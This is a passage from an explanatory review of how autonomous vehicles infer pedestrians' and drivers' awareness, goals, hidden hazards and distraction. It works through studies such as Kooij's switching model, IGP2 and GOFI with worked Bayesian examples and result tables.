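Inverse planning has to solve a planning problem for each possible set of desires. In the 2011 food-truck model, the student's liking for each of three trucks could take seven values, giving 343 combinations for one person on a tiny map. The number of possible beliefs can grow much faster. If ten objects could each be in any of five places, there are nearly ten million possible arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a common shortcut, tracking each object's position separately. That would take only 50 probabilities here, but it loses any information about how the objects' positions are related.

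Engineers also have to decide which beliefs and goals to include. *AutoToM* (2025) automates that choice by proposing a model of the person and adjusting it until it suits the question. However, it was designed for test questions about people's minds, not for traffic.

A system that infers only goals can already run fast enough for a moving robot. The method in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) updates the probability of every pairing of a goal with a value of *β* each time a person moves, then simulates many possible futures at once on a graphics processor. It produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent program on an ordinary processor, and it guided a real robot among several people. It needs no training data, only a list of places people might be going.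 But it does not estimate what people believe, so it can't represent a pedestrian who has not seen the robot.

### Simpler models of other minds

A full model of beliefs and desires does not always predict better than a simple one. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, collected 687 runs through on-screen mazes from 122 people recruited online. They asked each person to do six mazes, two under each of three conditions: seeing the whole maze and its exit, seeing the maze but not which of four exits was the right one, or seeing the exit but only the few squares around them. The researchers then tested how well different models predicted each move, using the same kind of score that trains motion forecasters, added up over each run. Lower scores are better:

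| What people could see | Model that assumes they know everything | Full belief model | Switching model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze and exit | 13.8 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Maze, but not which exit was right | 75.4 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Exit, but only nearby squares | 54.6 | 53.1 | 40.9 |
| All runs | 47.8 | 43.7 | 34.2 |

The switching model starts by assuming that the person knows everything, and changes to another simple model if the person's moves become too surprising. It had the best average score in every condition. On average, it took about twice as long as the simplest model, while the full model took about 28 times as long.

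The full model did badly when people could see everything, because it still allowed for mistaken beliefs that nobody held. When people didn't know which exit was right, the model that assumed they knew did by far the worst. Most pedestrians have seen the approaching car, so modelling their beliefs may add little on a typical street, but it could matter most for the few who have not.

Doering and colleagues' simulation also suggests that inferring beliefs often adds little. Removing the part of their network that estimated beliefs changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, while removing the part that estimated desires made those predictions much less accurate. The network was also poor at identifying false beliefs, even though it was trained with the right answers, which the simulator supplied but recordings of real people do not include.

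Switching saves computing time, but a car could not safely use it in this form. A person who takes a wrong turn in a maze can go back, so there is time to detect the model's mistake. A car that assumed every pedestrian had seen it might not detect an error until one stepped off the kerb. It would need to assume that a pedestrian had not seen it, or at least allow for that possibility, until it had evidence that she had.

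## Estimating whether a pedestrian has seen the car and will cross

If a car treats every pedestrian as unaware of it until it has evidence otherwise, it has only a second or two to find that evidence before she reaches the kerb. *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that uses images from a camera behind the windscreen to estimate whether a pedestrian has seen the car. The model covers one situation, in which a pedestrian walks towards the road in front of an approaching car that has the right of way, and either stops at the kerb or carries on.

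### Walking, standing and having seen the car

The model has two modes of movement. In the walking mode, the pedestrian moves at her own steady speed, which the software estimates as it tracks her. In the standing mode, she stays where she is. A model with these modes and nothing else can detect a stop only after she has begun to slow down. Kooij and colleagues therefore made the chance of switching modes depend on three yes-or-no questions:

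- Has she seen the car? The software estimates which way her head points. In the training data, the researchers counted her as seeing the car whenever her head pointed within 45° of it. Once she has seen it, the answer stays yes.
- Are she and the car on a collision course? The software works out how close they would pass if both kept their speed and direction.
- Is she at the kerb, where people who decide to wait usually stop?

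The software can't be sure of any answer, so it keeps a probability for each. The model contains no rewards and does no planning. Its probabilities of switching modes come from counts of how often people in the recordings switched under each combination of answers. Everyone recorded wanted to cross, so the model assumes that desire and represents only one belief, that a car is coming.

### One update

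With each new camera image, the software predicts, updates and then simplifies its estimates. Suppose a pedestrian on a collision course with the car is walking towards the kerb and is already close to where people stop. The software estimates a 30% chance that she has seen the car. The numbers in this example are invented.

To predict whether she will stop, the software assumes a 20% chance that she is looking at the car now. That leaves a 24% chance that she looked earlier but is not looking now, and a 56% chance that she has never looked. The chance that she has seen the car is therefore 44%. If people who have seen the car stop at this step 40% of the time and others 2% of the time, the chance that she stops is 0.44 × 40% + 0.56 × 2%, or about 19%.

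The new image then arrives. The head reading is six times as likely if she is looking at the car as if she is not, and her measured position fits walking twice as well as standing. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probabilities:

| State | Predicted | After the new image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking now, stops | 8% | 14% |
| Looking now, walks on | 12% | 42% |
| Looked earlier, stops | 10% | 3% |
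| Looked earlier, walks on | 14% | 8% |
| Never looked, stops | 1% | 0.3% |
| Never looked, walks on | 55% | 32% |

The chance that the pedestrian has seen the car has risen from 30% to 68%. The chance that she has already stopped is only 17%, because her position is still consistent with walking. But if the software predicts one step further without a new image, the chance that she has stopped rises to about 40%, so the forecast includes a possible stop before she has slowed down.

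The software also keeps a bell curve for the pedestrian's position in each mode. Each new image produces four curves, one for each pairing of previous and current mode, and the software merges them back into two. Without merging, the number of curves would double with every image and pass 65,000 after one second, since the camera takes 16 images a second.

As in inverse planning, the software also uses a pedestrian's movement to infer whether she has seen the car. If she nears the kerb without slowing, it lowers its estimate that she has. This helps when her head is in shadow or too far away for the software to tell where she is looking.

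### What the recordings showed

Kooij and colleagues filmed 58 short sequences with four male pedestrians at eight locations, and told the pedestrians and the driver how to behave. They trained the model on all the sequences but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each sequence. The scores are for forecasts about one second ahead. Each is the average logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the pedestrian's actual position, so higher (less negative) is better:

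| What the pedestrian did | All three questions | "Has seen the car" only | None of the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had time to cross, had not seen the car, crossed | −0.61 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Had time to cross, had seen the car, crossed | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| On a collision course, had not seen the car, crossed | −0.48 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| On a collision course, had seen the car, stopped | −0.33 | −1.13 | −1.26 |
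| On a collision course, had seen the car, crossed anyway | −0.90 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

The full model outperformed the version without the questions only for pedestrians who saw the car and stopped. For them, it assigned about 2.5 times as much probability to the actual position, and its average position error was up to 39 cm smaller, which matters because 30 cm can decide whether someone is in the car's path. For the pedestrian most at risk, who has not seen the car and walks in front of it, the full model did slightly worse than the version without the questions, which predicted that he would keep walking. The benefit in these tests was therefore mainly fewer false alarms.

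It is unclear how much of this benefit depends on awareness. For the pedestrians who stopped, awareness alone improved the score only from −1.26 to −1.13, and the collision course alone improved it to −0.80. The two together reached −0.70, and adding the kerb brought it to −0.33. Kooij and colleagues did not report a version with the collision course and the kerb but without awareness, which would have shown how much awareness adds to the other two.

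The pedestrians who saw the car and crossed anyway are a bigger worry. The researchers left them out of the training data, so the model learned that people who see a car on a collision course stop. Replacing the camera's head readings with hand-labelled ones improved the scores for the other two collision-course groups, but lowered this group's score from −0.90 to −3.67. That is roughly a thirtieth of the probability that the version without the questions gave. More accurate head readings made the model more confident in a rule that some people break. Kooij and colleagues consider the low score useful because it can warn the software that something unusual is happening and that it should use a simpler forecast, but the pedestrian may already be in the road by then.

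In *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (2019), Kooij, Flohr and colleagues extended the approach to cyclists. Their model again forecast positions one second ahead more accurately than a switching model without context. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes a related model by Blaiotta, which also has walking and standing modes and a marker for whether the pedestrian is aware of the oncoming vehicle.

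### Adding the person at the wheel

A collision also depends on whether the driver has seen the pedestrian. In *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation*, Roth, Stapel and colleagues (2022) modelled the car's motion using factors that match those for the pedestrian. The car is either driving or braking, and the chance that it starts to brake depends on whether the driver has looked at the pedestrian, whether the car and pedestrian are on a collision course, and how close the car is to where the pedestrian would cross.

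Four trained drivers and four pedestrians staged 93 encounters on two empty public roads, at a target speed of 20 km/h. The researchers told each person whether to watch the other, and a co-driver told the driver when to brake. In the encounters that represented a collision, the car stopped in time, and the researchers edited its recorded track to show it driving on.

For forecasts 1.5 s ahead, extending each path in a straight line gave the smallest position errors when nobody changed what they were doing, 65 cm for pedestrians and 52 cm for the car. When a pedestrian stopped or the car braked, the models that used awareness and the other cues mostly did better. Roth and colleagues reported the two cases separately because people in real traffic usually carry on as they were, so an overall average would favour the straight-line method.

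Adding the driver's gaze to the car's distance from the crossing point did not improve the path forecasts, but it appeared to help slightly with collision warnings. At a 1% false alarm rate, a model with only the pedestrian's awareness detected 18% of collisions 1.5 s ahead. Adding the car's position and the driver's gaze raised that to 27%. At 0.75 s ahead, both models detected nearly all collisions.

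These warnings would be hard to use. A car at 30 mph needs about 1.5 s of warning to stop, and that far ahead even the better model missed nearly three-quarters of the collisions. The 1% false alarm rate is also per forecast. At the study's 20 forecasts a second, a car would average one false alarm every five seconds with such a pedestrian in view, although the alarms would tend to cluster.

An AV has no driver whose gaze it could measure, but it doesn't need one because its own software plans the braking. The improvement from 18% to 27% came from forecasting the car's own movement better, so an AV would have that information without inferring anybody's state of mind. The pedestrian half applies to an AV unchanged, including the risk of expecting everyone who has seen the car to stop. In principle, the driver half could describe people in other cars, but Roth and colleagues measured gaze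 with four cameras inside the driver's vehicle.

In both studies, the researchers also told pedestrians who were watching the car to stop and those who weren't to walk on, except in the deliberately unusual cases. The results therefore show that software can use a link between awareness and stopping, but not how strong that link is on ordinary streets.

### Choosing a speed before the goal is clear

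An AV's plan depends on what it expects the pedestrian to do, so intention-aware planning solves prediction and planning together. "Intention" here means a person's goal, the place they are heading for. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues published an early version in 2013, and Bai and colleagues later applied the idea to driving through a crowd.

This model is again a POMDP, but now the car is the one making decisions with incomplete information. It can measure where everyone is, but where each pedestrian wants to go is hidden. The car keeps a probability for each possible goal, updates these probabilities as the pedestrian moves, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

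Suppose a pedestrian on the pavement ahead may be going to a bus stop on her side of the road (70%) or a shop on the other side (30%). The costs are invented and measured in seconds of delay, with the danger of a crash or an emergency stop counted as 100 s:

| Action | Cost if she goes to the bus stop | Cost if she crosses | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the same speed | 0 | 100 | 30 |
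| Ease off, watch, then decide | 1 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Stop now | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Easing off is the best choice when the planner allows for both of the pedestrian's possible goals, because it has little downside and her next few steps will show where she is going. A planner that considered only her most likely goal, reaching the bus stop, would keep its speed. With these penalties, the car should keep its speed only if the chance that she crosses is below about 1%, and stop immediately only if it is above two-thirds.

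Kooij and colleagues criticise Bandyopadhyay's model and similar ones for ignoring what the pedestrian has perceived. A person heading for the shop will behave differently depending on whether she has seen the car, so the planner also needs a hidden variable for awareness, which increases the number of mental states it has to track.

### How a pedestrian decides when to go

Neither the switching models nor goal-based planning explains how a pedestrian who has seen the car decides to cross. In the simplest models of this decision, she crosses if the gap in traffic is longer than some critical value. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, reviews a more detailed family, evidence accumulation models.

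These models build on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold and then acts:

*E*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *E*(*t*) + *r*Δ*t* + noise

*E* is the evidence so far, and *r*, the drift, is the average rate at which it builds up. Suppose a pedestrian crosses when *E* reaches 1. If the car is far away and *r* is 2 per second, she will typically decide after half a second. As the car approaches, crossing looks less safe, so *r* falls and may become negative. Because the evidence is noisy, some people start crossing before *r* falls and others wait. If the car then brakes visibly, *r* rises again and the people who waited start to cross.

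Such a model therefore predicts two waves of crossings in front of a car that gives way, and Tzigieras reports that models of this type have reproduced that pattern. Pekkanen and colleagues (2022) explained the timing of the late crossings by including the rate at which the time to collision changes. For a car at distance *D* and speed *v*, braking at rate *a*, the time to collision is *D*/*v*, and its rate of change is

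−1 + *aD*/*v*²

At a constant speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. If the car is braking just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, its deceleration is *a* = *v*²/2*D*, where *v* is its speed and *D* is its distance from the pedestrian, and the rate is −0.5. A pedestrian who can sense this rate doesn't need to work out the car's speed or distance to tell whether it will stop.

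### What pedestrians think the car is doing

Someone who has seen the car may still be wrong about what it will do. Tzigieras measured what 30 adults believed an approaching car was doing, using a virtual-reality room with a street projected on its walls and floor. The car had no visible driver and approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting 3 or 6 s away. It held its speed, braked steadily, or held its speed and then braked. Clips of each of the 18 combinations ended at four different points, which gave 72 clips. After each clip, participants judged whether the car was stopping for them or passing, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Tzigieras converted the answers into probabilities, so "stopping" with a confidence of 5 became a 75% belief that the car was stopping.

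He compared three explanations of these beliefs. In one, people watch how the time to collision changes and update their belief with Bayes' rule. In another, they consider what would suit the driver. Driving on saves time, and more so at higher speeds, while stopping requires uncomfortable braking but has some value as politeness. The final model combines the two:

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Typical error (percentage points) | Rank correlation with average beliefs |
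| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the car is doing | 7 | 15.3 | 0.89 |
| What would suit the driver | 5 | 6.8 | 0.98 |
| Both | 12 | 5.1 | 0.98 |

Participants doubted from the start that a fast, close car would stop. Watching the car's movement can't explain this doubt, because the time to collision changes at the same rate for every car that holds its speed. A car doing 55 km/h has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 3 s away but at only 1.3 m/s² for one 6 s away, so stopping is easier for the driver when the pedestrian is farther away. The model of what suits the driver captures this, but it fails when the car has almost stopped. By then, the model gives stopping and driving on nearly the same value, although participants were confident that the car was giving way.

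The combined model fitted best but has the most parameters, so Tzigieras checked for overfitting by refitting each model to 1,000 random samples of participants and testing it on the remaining participants. The model based only on the car's movement was clearly the worst, but the results of the other two overlapped. In a second experiment with 20 scenarios and 80 clips, which included cars that slowed early but did not stop, the combined model again came closest to the participants' average beliefs.

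An AV can measure its own speed, distance and braking, so it could use such a model to estimate what a pedestrian watching it expects it to do. The has-seen-vehicle models leave out this expectation and treat seeing the car as a reason to stop. A pedestrian who sees the car and wrongly concludes that it is giving way has a reason to step out, but a model that only represents awareness would predict that they will stop.

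However, the participants only gave opinions about clips and did not have to act on those opinions. Tzigieras cites an analysis of the same experiment by Tian and colleagues (2023), who also had the participants cross the virtual road. When the car was far away, crossing was negatively correlated with judging that the car was stopping, which suggests that participants relied on the size of the gap. When the car was close and giving way, the correlation was positive. Estimating what pedestrians expect the car to do may therefore help mainly with predicting late crossings.

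### Simulated pedestrians with limited eyesight

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver together instead of specifying how a pedestrian decides. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far pavement and loses half a point for each second taken and 40 points for a collision. The driver has similar rewards and loses 30 points for failing to give way at the crossing.

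The modelled pedestrian and driver also have human limits. The pedestrian judges the car's position from its angle below the horizon, with some error. If that error is 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the calculated uncertainty in the car's position is about 0.6 m at a distance of 10 m and 3.4 m at 25 m. The uncertainty is larger when she looks elsewhere, and she chooses where to look. She can change speed only between steps, and speeding up takes effort. The driver's acceleration changes gradually.

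Wang and colleagues tested the model on recordings from a zebra crossing without traffic lights in Leeds. After filtering, they had 34 encounters between one pedestrian and one car. Each simulation started from the real positions and speeds, and the researchers compared the simulated and real paths over six seconds:

| Model | Average displacement error | Final displacement error |
| --- | --- | --- |
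| Network trained to copy the recordings | 5.9 m | 11.5 m |
| Rewards, no human limits | 5.2 m | 11.8 m |
| Rewards, limited vision | 4.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Rewards, limited movement | 5.6 m | 9.4 m |
| Rewards, both limits | 2.9 m | 5.4 m |

Under both limits, the simulated pedestrian learned to look towards the car when it mattered, without being programmed to. When only her vision was limited, she had little reason to look, because she could dash across without penalty.

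The comparison with the copying network is weak evidence about large learned forecasters, because that network had only 34 encounters to learn from. The researchers fitted and tested the models on the same encounters, but the ranking stayed the same when they held back a third of the data at a time. Even the best model has an average error of nearly 3 m, and when the real car went first, its simulated pedestrian usually crossed ahead of the car. It is therefore better suited to populating a simulator than to forecasting a particular person's path. It also can't simulate the most dangerous pedestrian, one who doesn't know a car is there, because its pedestrians always know about the car and are uncertain only about its position and speed.

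### Phones and children

None of these models represents phone use. Kooij, Roth and their colleagues used only the horizontal direction of the head, so their models could count a pedestrian who faces the car while looking down at a screen as having seen it.

Engineers could account for phone use by lowering the assumed chance that a pedestrian is looking at the car. In the worked example, that chance was 20%, and one head reading raised the estimate that the pedestrian had seen the car from 30% to 68%. If the software detected a phone in her hand and assumed a 2% chance instead, the same reading would raise the estimate only to 33%. This would make the car more cautious, but engineers would need data on how often people using phones look up.

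The evidence on children is weaker still. Tzigieras's participants were aged 20 to 67, and Wang and colleagues gave every simulated pedestrian an eye height of 1.6 m. For a child with an eye height of 1.1 m, their formula increases the uncertainty about a car 25 m away from 3.4 m to 4.6 m, but they did not check whether real children see this way. The assumption that people stop once they have seen the car may also fail for a child chasing a ball. If so, detecting that the child has looked at the car would make the forecast worse.

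## Inferring drivers' goals, hidden hazards and distraction

An AV can rarely see what another driver is looking at, because glare on the windscreen can hide the driver's face and the face is usually not visible from behind. The AV therefore has to judge most drivers by how their cars move. But cars are more constrained than pedestrians, who can set off in any direction. A driver approaching a junction usually has only three or four ways to leave it, so software can consider every one.

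### Working out where a car is going

In this research, a driver's goal is a nearby place and not the final destination. *GRIT* (2021) gives the exits of a junction and the visible end of a lane as examples. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called IGP2 that estimates such goals by inverse planning. The researchers worked at the British company Five AI and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. IGP2 does the following for each nearby car:

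1. It lists the possible goals from the road layout. If the car has stopped in a place where it might be letting the AV in, it adds stopping there as a goal.
2. For each goal, it plans the best route from where the AV first saw the car, using a short list of manoeuvres such as following a lane, changing lane and turning. The best route is quick and smooth, and keeps a safe distance from the car in front.
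3. It plans a second route that starts with what the car has actually done and then continues to the goal as well as possible.
4. It compares the two. The difference is the extra cost that the driver has accepted if that really is the goal.
5. It updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule.

If *c* is the extra cost, the update is

*p*(goal | driving) ∝ exp(−*βc*) × *p*(goal)

where *β* is the rationality parameter, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1.

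Suppose a car ahead of the AV moves from the left lane to the right lane shortly before an exit on the right. The costs here are invented:

| Goal | Cost of the best route | Cost with the observed lane change | Extra cost | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the exit | 14.0 | 14.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| Stay on the road | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 14% |

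IGP2 compares the driving with the best route to the same goal, so the exit's higher overall cost doesn't count against it. The lane change adds 0.2 to the cost for a driver who is leaving and 2 for one who is staying. These give exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probability that the driver is leaving is 0.819/(0.819 + 0.135), or 86%.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one car in ten takes this exit, the same lane change raises the chance that the driver will take it from 10% to 40%. Engineers could set the starting probability from traffic counts or raise it when the car is signalling, although drivers sometimes leave an indicator on by mistake.

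The AV then plans its driving by simulating 30 possible futures every second. In each one, it draws a goal for every nearby car according to the probabilities. In the lane-change case, the other car slows down for the exit in most of the simulated futures, so the AV moves out of its lane early.

Albrecht and colleagues compared IGP2 with two simpler planners in simulated traffic, using 100 runs of each scene with different starting positions and speeds. One planner assumed that other cars would keep their speed and lane. The other also waited for every oncoming car with priority to pass. The figures are average times in seconds to complete the scene:

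| Scene | Inferring goals | Assuming constant speed | Always waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car that is about to exit | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Entering a road at a junction | 7.2 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Merging in front of a car that leaves a gap | 10.8 | 12.8 | 16.8 |

Inferring goals shortens the journey, since an AV that recognises that a car is leaving the roundabout doesn't have to wait for it. A version that planned only for each car's most likely goal was faster still in the last two scenes. But when the researchers made the other car accelerate unexpectedly and drive on, it hit the AV in 2–3% of runs. The full version had no collisions because it also planned for the less likely goals.

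The simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to explain them, so their behaviour was easier to interpret than that of real drivers, who miss exits and change their minds. GRIT, a later method from the same Edinburgh group, learns from recorded traffic instead. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), it builds decision trees, chains of simple questions about a car's movement, and the group evaluated it on four scenes from two sets of recordings. An engineer can read a decision tree and check what its output will be, which is much harder with a large neural network.

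### Hazards that another driver can see

A car might also change lane to avoid a broken-down van that the AV cannot see. IGP2 would wrongly count the lane change as evidence about the driver's goal. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to infer the goal and the hidden hazard together. Its algorithm, GOFI, plans routes for every combination of a goal and a possible hazard, then compares each with the observed driving.

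In one of Hanna and colleagues' scenes, a car in front of the AV slows down before a junction. The driver may be about to turn, or may be slowing for a pedestrian hidden from the AV by the car. Suppose that turning and going straight on are equally likely goals, and that there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian, the starting figure they used for hidden hazards. Slowing has no extra cost if the driver is turning or someone is crossing. Otherwise it has an extra cost of 3, which gives it a likelihood of exp(−3) = 0.05.

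| Situation | Before | How well slowing fits | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning, nobody crossing | 45% | 1 | 78.6% |
| Turning, pedestrian crossing | 5% | 1 | 8.7% |
| Going straight on, nobody crossing | 45% | 0.05 | 3.9% |
| Going straight on, pedestrian crossing | 5% | 1 | 8.7% |

The chance that someone is crossing has risen only from 10% to 17%, because turning is enough to explain why the car slowed. If the car is in a lane that only goes straight on, turning is ruled out and the chance of a pedestrian rises to 69%. Software that considered only goals would estimate a 95% chance that the car was turning and would not estimate the chance of a pedestrian at all.

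Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenes, each with one hidden hazard and one visible car that had two possible goals. The version that inferred only goals gave the true goal a lower probability than GOFI did. In the fourth scene, it inferred the wrong goal. The visible car had slowed because of a stopped car round a corner, but the goal-only version treated the slowing as evidence that the visible car would turn.

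In the main test, the AV never saw the hazard directly, and GOFI completed more runs without a collision than the goal-only version in all four scenes. In three of those scenes, the researchers also let the AV see the hazard once it came into view. GOFI then avoided every collision, but the goal-only version still crashed sometimes, partly because its planner updated only once a second.

The researchers had chosen scenes in which a hidden hazard would confuse goal recognition. When they removed the hazard from two of these scenes and changed the visible car's goal, the goal-only version identified the goal more accurately than GOFI. GOFI's estimated probability of a hazard rose briefly, then returned to 10% once the car's later movement explained its earlier behaviour.

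The number of routes to plan also grows quickly. GOFI needs two for each combination of goal and occupied hiding places, so a car with five possible goals near six possible hiding places would require 2 × 5 × 2⁶ = 640 routes. Hanna and colleagues point out that a computer could plan them in parallel.

The method also assumes that the other driver has noticed the hazard. Suppose a car going straight keeps its speed as it passes an area the AV can't see. With the same extra cost of 3 for driving on when someone is crossing, the estimated chance that a pedestrian is there falls from 10% to 0.6%. But if one driver in ten isn't watching the road, the correct figure is 1.6%, almost three times as high.

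### Drivers as sensors in real traffic

Hanna and colleagues specified in advance where a hazard might be. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, instead trained a neural network to fill in the hidden parts of a map from drivers' movements. They took the idea and the phrase "people as sensors" from a 2018 study by Afolabi and colleagues.

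The AV divides its surroundings into one-metre squares and marks each as occupied, free or unknown. For every visible driver, the network takes one second of movement and predicts several possible maps of the 20 by 30 m area ahead of the driver, each with a probability, because the same movement can have different causes. A driver at a steady speed may be on an empty road or in flowing traffic, and one who brakes may be stopping for one pedestrian or for a group. The software then combines the maps from different drivers to fill in the squares the AV can't see.

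The researchers used recordings of a busy junction without traffic lights, filmed from above, so they knew what was hidden from each car. They treated 578 of the recorded cars in turn as the AV and compared their network with two simpler methods that group similar movements together:

| Method | Occupied squares correct | Free squares correct | All squares correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Itkina and colleagues' network | 66% | 72% | 72% |
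| Simple grouping (k-means) | 83% | 68% | 68% |
| Grouping with probabilities (Gaussian mixture) | 84% | 66% | 66% |

The network was the most accurate overall, but the averages imply that only about 1–2% of the squares were occupied, and it failed to identify a third of those, compared with about a sixth for the other methods. Itkina and colleagues explain that the simpler methods tend to mark hidden squares as occupied. Failing to identify an occupied square is the more dangerous error for an AV deciding whether to pull out. The network also did best on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the two maps.

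The network runs 56 times a second, fast enough for use in a car. It has no information about traffic lights or lanes, so it can't distinguish a driver who has stopped for a red light from one who has stopped for a person. Using it to decide when to go is also riskier than using it to decide when to slow down. If a driver who was waiting to turn left starts to move, the network infers that the road ahead of her is clear, but the gap may be long enough only for her to get through.

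### Preferences and driving styles

Two drivers with the same goal and view can behave differently, for example because one is in a hurry. Inverse reinforcement learning usually estimates such preferences as weights on a few features. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) used progress, comfort and safety.

Their method also estimates how deeply each driver reasons about the other. A level-0 driver treats other cars as if they were stationary. A level-1 driver expects others to behave like level-0 drivers and plans accordingly, a level-2 driver expects level-1 behaviour, and so on. The method fits the weights and levels together to explain the recordings as well as possible.

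The researchers trained it on 30 real encounters in which one car had to merge into another's lane. They found that drivers who already had the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort, while merging drivers balanced both against safety. They then used the learned preferences to recreate 15 other merges and checked whether each driver yielded as in the recording:

| Method | Decisions to yield or not that matched |
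| --- | --- |
| Estimates each driver's level | 93% |
| Assumes everyone is at level 1 | 73% |
| Assigns one driver to lead and the other to follow | 60% |

These scores are uncertain because they come from only 15 merges. If 93% means 14 correct out of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%. The test also measured how well each method could reproduce an encounter, which is easier than forecasting it in the first second. The method assumes that a driver's level stays constant, but Tian and colleagues noticed drivers in the recordings competing at the start of a merge to see who would give way.

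*StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) classifies a driver's style without estimating preferences. The software treats cars as points in a network and links those that are close together. It classifies a car as speeding if the car gains new links quickly by repeatedly catching up with slower cars, and as weaving if the car moves back and forth between the edge and the centre of the group.

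Chandra and colleagues compared the moment when a manoeuvre was most pronounced, according to their software, with the moment that human viewers had marked on video. The average difference ranged from 0.06 s for weaving in India to 1.28 s for weaving in Singapore. They did not use classification accuracy as a measure because they found that their rules always classified 100% of drivers correctly. The test doesn't measure false alarms in ordinary traffic, which could be frequent even if a detector's timing is very accurate on clips of aggressive manoeuvres.

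StylePredict is described as a machine theory of mind, but it only labels a pattern of movement. It can't distinguish a habitually aggressive driver from someone rushing to hospital. This may not matter for a forecast of the next few seconds, since both drivers will probably overtake.

### Slowing down because of what might be there

Driving style can't explain why a careful driver slows beside a parked bus when the road looks empty. Researchers at Waymo and two American universities modelled this behaviour with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to make their observations match what they expect and prefer. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, simulated a driver who considers possible plans for the next four seconds and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy":

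*G* = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected result matches the driver's preferences, such as staying near the speed limit, braking gently and not hitting anyone. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind the bus, she expects to gain 0.72 bits of information from a look that settles the question. At 1% she expects to gain 0.08 bits, and if she is certain that nobody is there, she expects to gain none.

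In the simulation, the driver approaches the bus at 10 m/s (22 mph). If she believes there is a 20% chance that someone is behind it, she slows down until she can see past the bus, then speeds up again. If she is free to move sideways, she also shifts left in her lane, which lets her see whether anyone is there about one second sooner. If she believes the chance is 0%, she keeps her speed, even though the true chance is still 20%. Engström and colleagues compare this false certainty to that of a new driver who hasn't learned the danger or a drunk driver who is overconfident.

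An AV could use such a model to predict that an attentive driver will slow beside a parked bus even when nobody is there. But the prediction depends on how strongly the driver believes someone might be there, which the AV can't observe until the driver slows. The researchers also did not compare the model with recordings of real drivers, so the bus simulation shows only that the model behaves sensibly.

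*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compares a related model with human data. Its simulated driver assumes that other drivers will obey the rules, such as by staying in their lane. When one doesn't, surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the simulated driver makes a new plan, much like in Waymo's attentive-driver model. The researchers tuned the model by hand to match how people respond when the car ahead brakes suddenly or an oncoming car swerves across. With the same settings, it closely reproduced how people in a Canadian study responded to a car that failed to give way at a junction. The simulated driver always assumes that the other car will not react to her, which is reasonable in the last second before a crash but not when two drivers are negotiating a merge.

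### Distracted and impaired drivers

Engström and colleagues used the same model to simulate a driver who keeps looking away from the road, for instance to text. While she looks away, the car drifts and she becomes less sure of its position in the lane. She looks back and corrects the steering, and she slows down so that she can look away for longer. Compared with a driver who watches the road, the simulated driver wanders more within the lane, makes more large steering corrections and drives more slowly, as earlier studies found in real drivers. Another car could detect all of these signs.

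Many existing distraction detectors use a camera inside the car, which gives them a close view of the driver's eyes and hands. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) notes that these detectors may still treat a glance away from the road as distraction when the driver is checking for traffic. An AV has no access to the cameras in other people's cars, so the detectors' accuracy figures don't apply to its judgements of other drivers.

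An AV could try to detect distraction by looking through other cars' windows. For *Detection of Distracted Driving using Deep Learning Algorithm*, a crew drove through New Jersey filming other drivers with high-resolution cameras. The researchers labelled more than 26,000 images and trained a neural network that recognised distraction with 90.9% accuracy. If 5% of drivers are distracted and the network is equally accurate for distracted and attentive drivers, only about a third of the drivers it flags will be distracted. Glare is another problem, and *Identification of Driver Phone Usage Violations via State-of-the-Art Object Detection with Tracking* (2021) explores a polarising filter to reduce it. That system uses fixed roadside cameras, which can capture each car when it reaches a good position, while an AV has to work with whatever angle it gets.

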